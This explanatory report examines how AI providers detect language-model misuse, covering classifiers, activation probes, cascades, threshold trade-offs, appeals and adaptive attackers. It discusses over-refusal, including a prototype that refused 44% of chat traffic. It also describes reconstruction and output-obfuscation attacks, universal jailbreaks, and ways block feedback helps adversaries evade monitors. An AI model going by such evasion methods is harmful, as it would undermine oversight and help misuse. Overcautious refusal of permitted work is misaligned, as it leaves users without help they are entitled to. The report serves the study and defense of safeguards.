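# Automated moderation of language model misuse: how it holds up against adversaries who adapt, and what human review and incident reporting need

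## What happens between a harmful request and a decision about the user?

Large language models are programs that answer questions, write text and code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies that run them, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), forbid uses such as planning violence, developing weapons or breaking into other people's systems. Misuse means using a model to cause or prepare harm in violation of those rules. Both companies look for misuse first with software and then with human reviewers, because there is too much text for people to review alone. Anthropic's detectors must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025).

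Some users respond to a refusal by rewording the request, splitting it into smaller ones or coming back under a new account. These users are adaptive adversaries, and a safeguard that works well against everyone else may work badly against them. Most of what outsiders know about the safeguards comes from the companies' own descriptions, which are decent evidence of how they built the system but much weaker evidence of how well it performs.

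### One request, stage by stage

In a hypothetical case, a technician fired by a regional hospital asks a chatbot for help getting into the hospital's network and shutting it down.

The first safeguard against this is the model itself, which its developer has trained to decline such requests. A refusal adds no delay because it is the model's answer. But the model mostly has only the conversation to go on, and the hospital's own security staff might ask something very similar, so it can help an attacker or refuse a legitimate user. Its training can also be defeated by a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to withhold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, describes a test with hacking-related jailbreaks in which Astra refused 91.5% and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI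 had built the prompts to beat its earlier models, so the gap probably overstates Astra's advantage. The test also ran with the other safeguards switched off, which are meant to catch requests like the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse.

Suppose the technician now presents the request as an authorised security test, and the model begins to answer. A classifier, which is a model that scores text or another model's internal state for signs of prohibited use, may then intervene. For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check looks at the content, and the answer then either stops or resumes. Anthropic can also add instructions the user doesn't see to steer its model's reply, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the reply. These checks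 have to run while the user waits, which limits how much computation each can use. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) justifies a separate offline stage on the grounds that classifiers run after the fact can outperform real-time ones, because they aren't bound by the same limits on delay and computation. Offline analysis can also compare a user's conversations over time. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and then searches the summaries for signs of misuse across an account, which may reveal a pattern that no single message contains. However, offline analysis cannot take back a useful answer that a user has already received. It is therefore important to measure the time to action, which runs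 from the first detectable sign of misuse to a step that stops it.

Each of these detectors can raise a flag, which is a decision that an exchange or account needs blocking or a closer look. Escalation means passing a flagged case to a stronger detector, a person or an outside authority. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who read the flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, then find a violation, escalate the case or dismiss it. These reviewers have far more context than the real-time classifier had, but they still cannot check from text alone whether the technician has a contract to test the hospital's network.

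Reviewers also depend on classifiers and reports to bring them cases. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* explains that, in this area, experts review content only when a classifier flags possible abuse. A case that every detector missed must therefore reach reviewers another way, such as through the reports from users and other outsiders described in OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Not every flag leads to human review. For biological and cyber risks, OpenAI's Astra document says that accounts that cross a threshold will get deeper automated review, but manual review only "in certain cases".

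If the finding goes against the technician, the company can take several measures short of a ban. With Astra, OpenAI may watch the account more closely, block more of its requests or limit its access to the sensitive capabilities. A ban can extend to the same person's other accounts, and OpenAI says it takes steps to detect new ones. The typical mistake at this stage is to penalize the wrong party. Many businesses build a model into their own products through a programming interface (API). Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that the company ties API warnings to violations across the customer's entire account, so a few bad users can bring a warning on a business that serves many. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier to each end user so that it can act against the individual.

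An appeal is the user's first chance to give the company their side, and it is slow. OpenAI aims to finish reviews within 10 business days, according to its *UK Online Safety Act* page, and Anthropic warns on its help page of longer waits than normal. In *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals between January and June 2026, so about one appeal in ten succeeded. For the previous half-year, it had reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals, a success rate of about one in thirty. These figures don't show how often bans are mistaken, because only about 3.5% of banned accounts appealed and the totals include bans for using the service from an unsupported country, which may have nothing to do with harm.

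A referral is a provider's report of a user to police or another authority without a prior legal demand. OpenAI refers users to the police only when a more in-depth investigation finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It is hard to tell whether the technician's anger meets that test, and either error is serious. Police could be sent to the home of someone who was only venting, or the company could fail to report a user who then attacks a hospital.

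An incident report is a structured account of a harm, near miss or safeguard failure that goes to a regulator or shared body. It comes last and has the benefit of hindsight, but it can include only what someone recorded. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that operators should treat security failures as a normal part of running these systems and keep logs accordingly. The signs of misuse they list include repeated attempts to get round a refusal, which the technician has already made.

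### Counting the mistakes

Four measures describe how often a detector errs. Imagine 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector that produces these counts:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 80 of 1,079, or about 7%. The detector wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a hundred, but most of its flags are still false alarms because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones. If only 10 of the 100,000 were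 harmful, with the same recall and false positive rate, precision would drop below 1%.

Recall and the false positive rate usually pull against each other. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested OpenAI's safeguarded models with requests that they should refuse and requests that they should allow. By OpenAI's account, Astra refused 82.9% of the first group, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of the harmless requests where Sol had allowed 99%. If we count a refusal as a flag, recall rose by a quarter and the false positive rate almost quintupled. At a base rate of one in a thousand, precision would fall from about 6% to under 2%. (Ordinary traffic is kinder than this, since most harmless questions come nowhere near biology.)

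A company may well accept blocking more innocent requests if the harm it wants to prevent is serious enough. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, setting a wider "safety margin" than for other models to be surer of blocking dangerous requests.

The 20 missed cases are the hardest of the table's four cells to count. A company can estimate its false alarms by having people read a sample of the flags. The missed cases are unmarked among almost 99,000 other conversations, so recall figures generally come from test sets labelled in advance. Those figures apply to the kinds of messages in the test set, but an adversary can send other kinds.

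### The spam-filter precedent

Email providers ran into this problem two decades ago. Early statistical spam filters compared the words in a message with those typical of spam and of legitimate mail. They worked well until spammers began disguising their messages, and each time engineers adjusted the filters, spammers found new disguises. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats this as a game between two players. The sender can change a message x into another version x′ at a cost W(x, x′), and gains ΔU if the filter lets the new version through. The sender makes the lowest-cost change that works, and only if W(x, x′) < ΔU. A spammer, for instance, will not change an advertisement so much that it no longer sells anything. A filter that can be evaded can therefore still be useful, as long as the cost of evasion exceeds the gain. The paper also explains that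 the usual methods for data that shift over time are inadequate here because they don't account for changes caused by the filter itself.

Their model assumed that each side knew everything about the other, which real opponents don't. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how much partial knowledge helped spammers, using filters trained on 500,000 labelled Hotmail messages. Spammers who could test messages against the filter needed about 30 added words to get half of the blocked spam through, while those who had to guess needed up to 150. Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. Filters retrained on disguised messages blocked roughly as much spam as before the attack. But the retrained filters were tested only on more of the same disguises, and Lowd and Meek acknowledged that they could only hope engineers would retrain faster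 than spammers adapted.

Spam is an imperfect parallel for language model misuse. A spammer needs to get many messages through, but someone with a harmful plan may need only one good answer. The provider does have an advantage, because people normally test a model's safeguards on the provider's own service, where each test can leave a trace in the logs.

### What a block gives away

This is why it matters whether the user notices a detector's decision. A block prevents the harm in that exchange if it comes in time, but it also shows the technician that this wording failed. Feedback of this sort made Lowd and Meek's spammers much more efficient. Silent flagging lets evidence build up without giving the adversary any particular reason to change course, but it also lets the answer through. Anthropic's steering falls between these two, since the user receives a reply, perhaps a less useful one,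 with no clear sign of why.

Neither blocking a user immediately nor continuing to watch them is better in general. Blocking is hard to argue against when a single answer could do serious damage, whatever it reveals to the user, but a provider can watch for longer when the harm requires many answers. OpenAI reasons similarly about biological weapons. It worries less about one response getting past one layer of safeguards because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with problems along the way. If that hypothesis is wrong, watching for longer could allow serious harm.

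A ban is the clearest signal to a user that their activity has been flagged, and explaining the ban reveals even more. Fairness favors an explanation because a user who has lost an account wants to know why, but an adversary would like the same information. OpenAI says only that it "may" notify the user with details and reasons.

### Who is on the other side

A claim that a safeguard withstands an adaptive adversary means little unless it specifies what the adversary can observe, how many attempts and accounts they have, and how skilled they are. Ordinary users see either an answer or no answer. OpenAI hired private firms for red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard in order to measure and improve it). These firms could see which stage of the system had blocked them, so they could probe weak points far more systematically. One of OpenAI's tests also sets a number of attempts,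 n, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n.

An impulsive user has little of any of this. They are angry or desperate when they write, use their usual account, reword the request a few times and may give up after a refusal. For this user, a detector's speed matters more than its robustness, because the person may act within hours and without further help from the model.

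A persistent individual keeps coming back, which gives the provider time to respond. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic assumes that people with a basic scientific education who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers against a newly found weakness in 1 to 10 days, though a fundamental flaw may take weeks or months to fix. It acknowledges some uncertainty about the assumption, since a novice might get a workable plan in a short exchange and carry it out offline. Our technician could go from an impulsive request to persistent attempts within a single weekend, and a reviewer could not tell this from the first evening's log.

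Organised groups can pay for accounts, specialists and time that individuals lack. OpenAI's planning for cyber misuse includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products, as well as attackers who take over a trusted customer's identity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm. WDBO reported that the actors ranged from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propaganda groups. The number of operations that Anthropic missed is again unknown, and a well-funded group has the best chance of remaining undetected.

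## How do automated detectors decide what to flag?

Almost every automated detector scores an exchange for how likely it is to be harmful and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Designs differ mostly in where the score comes from. A provider can train a classifier on examples of harmful and harmless text, ask a general language model whether the text breaks a written policy, or measure the internal activity of the model that is answering the user. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, a system from January 2026 that guards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, combines a trained classifier with a measurement of internal activity.

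### Turning written rules into training examples

Traditionally, staff label thousands of examples by hand and train a classifier on them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such a classifier is never given the policy behind the labels and has to infer it from what the harmful examples have in common. Any change of policy requires retraining the classifier.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had a language model write the examples instead. They started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed and what isn't. The chemical-weapons version permits explaining high-school chemistry and prohibits acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples and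 applied known jailbreak techniques to them, so that the classifier would learn to recognize the same content in different wordings. They also added harmless text from outside contractors to reduce false positives.

The permitted half of the constitution turned out to be very important. An early prototype, which the researchers had tuned for robustness above all, refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a commercial product. To fix this, they greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and varied the examples more widely.

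Written rules also make it easier to respond to a new threat, since staff can add a category and generate examples for it. But the examples still come from one model, and real users may write differently.

### Why the question and the answer belong together

The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the user's message before the model replied, and the other checked the reply without seeing the message. The second classifier predicted at each token whether the complete reply would be harmful, so the system could stop a reply partway through.

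*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past this arrangement in further testing. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a harmful request into pieces that look harmless separately, and the model puts them back together. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, sometimes so that it makes sense only to someone who has seen the question.

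The answer "Double the quantity and leave it overnight" is good advice about bread dough but might be dangerous advice about something else, and nobody can tell which from the answer alone. The question alone isn't enough either, because the model may refuse it or give a harmless answer, and because the meaning of a question split into fragments may become clear only when the model starts to reassemble it.

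Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to an exchange classifier, which checks the user's message first and then checks the reply together with that message as the model generates it. They didn't need a new training method because the existing input classifier worked well when given the reply too. Red-teamers then found serious weaknesses less than half as often per attempt. But computation rose by 50%, since a larger classifier had to score the output.

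Disguise also hurts the attacker by making the model less accurate, much as altering a spam message carries a penalty in Dalvi and colleagues' model. On a test of very difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that split up the request and disguised the output, and to 49% under another. The difference between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

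### Giving a model the policy itself

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, is a pair of models that anyone can download. Each takes a policy and a piece of text, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. gpt-oss-safeguard is the public version of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for reaching the same verdicts as human experts. The main advantage is that a provider that discovers a new kind of misuse can rewrite the policy and apply it immediately, without collecting examples or retraining.

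The verdicts are far from perfect. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model was 46.3% accurate on an internal test with several policies at once. The model it was built on scored 32.5%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, because an answer counts as correct only if the verdict is right under every policy. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would get all five right only 47% of the time, assuming independent errors. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and suggests that training one may be worth the effort for more complex risks.

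The written reasoning may help human reviewers understand a flag, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. So reviewers still have to check the verdict against the conversation.

Using a detector that can follow instructions is also risky, because it has to process text from the adversary. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could override the system's instructions, and the smaller model kept following the system's instructions in 51.2% of cases, compared with 63.9% for the model it was built on. OpenAI tested the models as chatbots, a use it advises against, so the rates may be quite different in moderation.

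Reasoning at this length takes a lot of time and computation. In some launches, OpenAI has used as much as 16% of its total computation for safety reasoning. To reduce the load for biology and self-harm, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out conversations on those topics and runs Safety Reasoner only on those conversations.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to reduce the computation needed. After each of Claude's replies, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude gives the type of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger detector flagged, and 94% of the high-priority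 ones, at a 1% false positive rate. However, these percentages don't account for misuse that both detectors missed. The method also depends on the judgement of a model that the user may have just persuaded to help with misuse.

### Measuring the model's internal activity

As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. These numbers carry information about the text so far and about what the model is likely to write next. A linear probe is a very small classifier that multiplies the activations by a set of learned weights and adds up the results:

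pₜ = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. The sum in brackets is the raw score, or logit, written here as zₜ. The function σ turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. A raw score of 0 becomes 50%, 3 becomes about 95%, and −3 becomes about 5%. Cunningham and colleagues used activations from every layer because their probe missed more attacks when it used fewer layers.

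The main advantage of probes is that they add little computation, since the model has to compute its activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all the layers of a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. Earlier work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. The drawback is that a probe's weights fit only one model, so a provider has to train a new probe for each model it releases.

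**Averaging over a window.** A probe produces a score at every token, and a single odd token can push the score up for no good reason. If one high score were enough to stop a reply, harmless replies would stop all the time. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore replace each raw score with the average of the last M scores, where M is 16:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens score −3 and the sixteenth scores 6. The last token alone would give a probability of harm above 99%, but the average over the 16-token window is about −2.4, which gives a probability of 8%, so the probe doesn't flag the text. Harmful passages usually score high for many tokens in a row, so the probe still flags them. Much longer windows made the probe worse. In live use, Anthropic replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the system then stores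 only one number between tokens.

**Weighting the loss.** Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The usual loss for a yes-or-no label is binary cross-entropy, written ℓ below, which grows steeply when a prediction is confident and wrong. Anthropic's labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to make a prediction at every token.

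Imagine two training conversations that open with the same questions about how a factory stores its solvents. One stays harmless and the other ends with a prohibited request. With an ordinary loss, the shared opening counts as harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% for a passage with nothing wrong in it. The softmax-weighted loss prevents this by giving each token a weight that depends on its score:

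L = Σₜ wₜ · ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. Anthropic set it to 1, so a token with an average score of 3 has about 400 times the weight of a token with −3. The probe can then give the opening of a harmful exchange a low score with almost no penalty, as long as its score rises when the harmful part begins. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts most of the penalty on the worst false alarm, which suits a system where one flag ends the reply. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of missed attacks, and combining them worked best.

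How a probe combines its scores over a very long text also matters. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested this at Google DeepMind by placing hacking requests inside huge bodies of harmless code, close to a million tokens in all. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the requests, because a few harmful lines barely change the average. A version that took the highest value of a running average missed under 2%, but it flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The design the researchers chose scores windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to the more informative tokens in each, and uses the highest window score. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, but still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several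 turns.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* claims that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. This may be partly right, but using activations is not enough by itself to make a detector robust. When Kramár and colleagues applied publicly known jailbreaks to hacking requests, a probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 70% of them, while their chosen design, which used the same model's activations, missed only 2.4%.

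### The cascade

A cascade is a chain of detectors in which a cheap one screens everything and a costly one sees only what the first flags. In Constitutional Classifiers++, the probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. When the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and combines the two raw scores:

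z(final) = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7, or about a one in three probability that the case is harmful. The combined score therefore rates the case as probably harmless, although the probe's score alone indicated harm.

Anthropic ran the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Out of 100,000 exchanges, that is about 5,500 escalations and 50 flags, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what it received. A false alarm from the probe takes only a little extra computation and the user never notices it, so Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low. The probe still has to catch most harmful exchanges, because the second stage checks only what the probe escalates. If the probe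 escalated 95% of harmful exchanges and the second stage flagged 95% of those, the system would catch only about 90%.

Anthropic first built a cascade from two text classifiers. The smaller one used about a third as much compute as the larger one and screened all traffic, passing about 10% to the larger one. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade used an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, more than three-quarters of it for screening. Screening with a probe instead takes almost no compute. With 5.5% of traffic going to the second stage, the average drops to about 0.055 units, an eightfold saving that agrees with what Cunningham and colleagues reported.

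Google DeepMind's cascade has two thresholds. Below the lower one, the probe's classification of a message as harmless is final. Above the upper one, the probe can flag the message on its own. A language model decides the cases in between, about 8% of messages at the setting Kramár and colleagues highlight. The combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the language model's cost with Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the error bars were wide, and the exact ranking could easily change with more data. Anthropic's arrangement is more cautious about flagging users, because every flag depends on both detectors.

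### Combining detectors that make different mistakes

Why does Anthropic keep the probe's score after calling in a better classifier? The reason is statistical. Suppose two detectors are equally accurate, and each one's score is the right answer plus a random error with variance s². If the errors have correlation ρ, the average of the two scores has an error variance of

s²(1 + ρ) / 2

When the correlation ρ between two detectors' errors is 1, they make the same mistakes and averaging their scores does not help. Averaging reduces the error variance by 5% when ρ = 0.9 and by 35% when ρ = 0.3. A provider can therefore gain more from adding a detector that makes different mistakes than from adding a slightly better detector of the kind it already has.

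Anthropic's measurements fit this. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also helped much more than combining the two text classifiers, which gave only a modest improvement. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe picks up signals that the text classifier misses, although both learned from the same kind of data. The correlation is indirect evidence, since it covers all the scores and not just the mistakes. The researchers also used the test data to choose the best weights for each combination, which inflates the results, but probably not by much, because equal weights did almost as well.

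### What changed since 2025

The 2025 system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic says the new system adds about 1% to the cost and has a refusal rate of 0.05%, which it calls an 87% drop. The new system is better, but comparing these figures overstates the improvement.

The two overhead figures use different baselines. The 23.7% is relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the 1% is relative to Claude Opus 4, a larger model on which any given classifier adds a smaller percentage. The refusal figures have a similar problem. Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38-point increase on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 conversations. They also used a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. When the rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method had a false positive rate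 of about 1.74%.

Cunningham and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, because they rebuilt the older design and measured all the systems in similar ways:

| System | Computation, relative to the older design | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
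| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

By this measure, computation fell by a factor of almost 30 and refusals by about a third. The final system refuses slightly more often than the two before it, but the last step greatly reduced computation and, in Anthropic's red-teaming, improved resistance to attack.

Anthropic's announcement also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system refused, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. False positives are therefore rare, at no more than about 50 in 100,000 queries. We can't calculate precision from this figure alone, because precision depends on how many of those 50 queries were harmful.

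### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Nothing in the classifier determines the right setting, so someone has to decide how much missed misuse matters compared with false positives.

Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, such as adding no more than 0.5 percentage points on ordinary multi-turn conversations. They then tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Kramár and colleagues weighted each type of error and looked for the lowest total. The weights were 5 for a missed attack, 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question, and 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic. With these weights, lowering a threshold to catch 5% more attacks isn't worth it if that flags another 1% of ordinary traffic, because the gain (5 × 5 = 25)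 is smaller than the loss (50 × 1 = 50). The heavy weight on ordinary traffic is a value judgement, which the researchers justify by pointing out that real attacks are very rare.

A probe for hacking misuse, which Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built at the AI company Reflection AI, shows how steep the trade can be. They set one threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless conversations in a validation set, and another to flag at most 5%. On separate test conversations, recall was 80.2% at the first setting and 94.1% at the second, with false positive rates of 0.98% and 5.44%. Applied to 100,000 conversations of which 100 are harmful, those rates would give:

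| Setting | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% limit | 80 | 979 | 7.6% |
| 5% limit | 94 | 5,435 | 1.7% |

The looser setting finds 14 more harmful conversations but produces about 4,450 more false alarms, or around 320 for each extra case. That may be worthwhile if a stronger classifier checks the flagged conversations next, but it is much harder to justify if a person has to. However, the test deliberately included difficult harmless conversations. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the looser setting flagged only 0.56%.

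### Reflection AI's probe for cyber misuse

Reflection AI built a probe for its own model, Beam, and published it in November 2026. The probe is more elaborate than Anthropic's linear probe and has a small memory that it updates at every token, so its score can depend on things the user wrote much earlier. Hacking with an AI agent may take hundreds of steps, most of them unremarkable. A detector with no record of what came before might score the fired technician's command to wipe a hospital database as routine maintenance.

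The training labels also cover smaller pieces of text. Anthropic labels a whole exchange, but Alfano and colleagues divided each conversation into chunks, such as a request, an action or an explanation, and had a language model label each chunk. They trained the probe on over a million of these labels. Similar probes trained with a single label per conversation were slightly better at recognizing harmful conversations but much worse at locating the harm.

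At the 5% setting, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor based on Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that scored each chunk in a single step. With 64 users at once, the probe reduced Beam's output speed by 4.8% when it shared the model's chips and by 0.6% when it ran on a separate, extra chip.

Some of the probe's 20-point lead in recall over Kimi K3 comes from flagging more freely. The 5% limit applies to whole conversations, and within it the probe flagged 10.8% of the harmless chunks, against 7.2% for Kimi K3. When the researchers checked these false alarms, many of those in harmful conversations appeared to contain harm that the labels had missed. If the task is only to recognize that a conversation contains harm somewhere, the gap almost disappears at the 5% limit, with 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3. At the 1% limit the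 gap is larger, with 80.2% for the probe and 64.9% for Kimi K3.

The probe's clearest advantage is in finding the harmful step, which is very useful for stopping an agent before it runs a command but less useful for reviewing an account the next day. But on a separate set of single questions about hacking, the text monitors did better than the probe when false positives had to stay low.

The comparison also favours the probe in one respect. It learned from labels made by the same process as the test labels, so it could pick up patterns specific to that process, while the text monitors had only a written policy to follow.

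### What a fixed test set cannot measure

The labelled test sets behind these recall figures tend to leave out the hardest cases. Reflection AI's labelling model labelled a chunk only when every line of reasoning it followed reached the same verdict. The researchers excluded the remaining chunks from training and scoring, so the 93.1% recall applies only to chunks that were clear enough to label. The excluded chunks could easily include a request from someone who might or might not have permission to test a hospital's network.

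The examples may also be easier than real traffic. At the 1% setting, Reflection AI's probe caught 92% of the harmful conversations generated by the company's own red-teaming software, but only 73% of those in its deployment data. Training on synthetic examples is hard to avoid when real ones are scarce, but testing only on synthetic examples would have made the probe look much more effective. Tests can also leave out very long inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cut the conversations in their probe comparisons to 20,000 tokens, far shorter than the prompts on which the simplest of Google DeepMind's probes missed almost everything.

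A test of the classifier can also miss faults in the system around it. During red-teaming of the 2025 prototype, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain. The classifier had flagged the content, which a test of the classifier alone would have counted as a success, but a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag.

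Most importantly, the examples in a fixed set don't change in response to the detector. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had already succeeded against Beam and estimated that the probe would have cut the attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain the prohibited result) from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacking program devised those attacks without feedback from the probe, so it had no chance to adapt them to evade it.

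## How well does detection hold up when the adversary keeps rephrasing?

A detector that stops 99% of attempts sounds strong, but an adaptive adversary can make more than one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of evading detection, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% over ten attempts, 63% over 100 and 95% over 300. To keep that chance at 1% over 100 attempts, a provider would need a 99.99% probability of stopping each one.

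Real attempts aren't independent. The formula overstates the chance of success for an adversary who keeps sending much the same message, because a classifier will usually give the same text the same score each time. It understates the chance for one who learns from each refusal. Suppose the probability of success starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with every failure. The adversary then needs only 36 attempts, instead of 100, to reach a 63% chance of at least one success.

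*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains by learning from its earlier attempts. One language model tried to manipulate a second into breaking its instructions while the second worked as an agent on office tasks such as sorting support tickets. On three of these tasks, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the agent's replies succeeded within 15 attempts in 13 of 36 runs. An attacker with 15 attempts but no record of them succeeded in none of 36. Three tasks is a small selection, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance.

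### Does the disguised answer still help?

Getting past a detector helps the adversary only if the answer is useful. If only a third of the answers that get through are useful, the effective success rate falls from 1% to 0.33% per attempt, and the chance of getting a useful answer within 100 attempts falls from 63% to 28%. The adversary would need 300 attempts to get back to 63%.

Disguise can make a model's answers less accurate. The two attacks that lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions did more harm than the raw scores suggest, because guessing alone scores 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. If we assume that the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, it knew about 66% of the answers without a disguise, 32% under the milder attack and 10% under the harsher one. Someone planning a dangerous experiment from answers given under the harsher attack would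 mostly be following guesses, and couldn't easily tell which answers were right.

But skilled attackers can evidently avoid much of this loss of quality. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models and their safeguards, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its universal jailbreaks extracted prohibited information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. A provider can therefore rely on the loss of quality mainly against people who use crude disguises, and a robustness test has to grade the answers as well as count how many get through.

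### Anthropic's red-teaming of four systems

Anthropic graded answers this way when it red-teamed the four versions of Constitutional Classifiers whose costs and refusal rates appear above. These exercises tested the model and its real-time classifiers together, but not measures against accounts, because the participants had authorised access.

Cunningham and colleagues gave participants eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and asked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. Language models wrote a checklist for each question, based on answers from a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it earned at least half as many checklist points as the unprotected model did. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it passed on at least six of the eight questions. The bounty rose with the number of questions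 answered, up to a maximum of between $25,000 and $35,000 depending on the round.

The halfway mark is somewhat arbitrary, because half of the points might be enough for an expert who can fill in the rest but useless to a novice if an essential step is missing.

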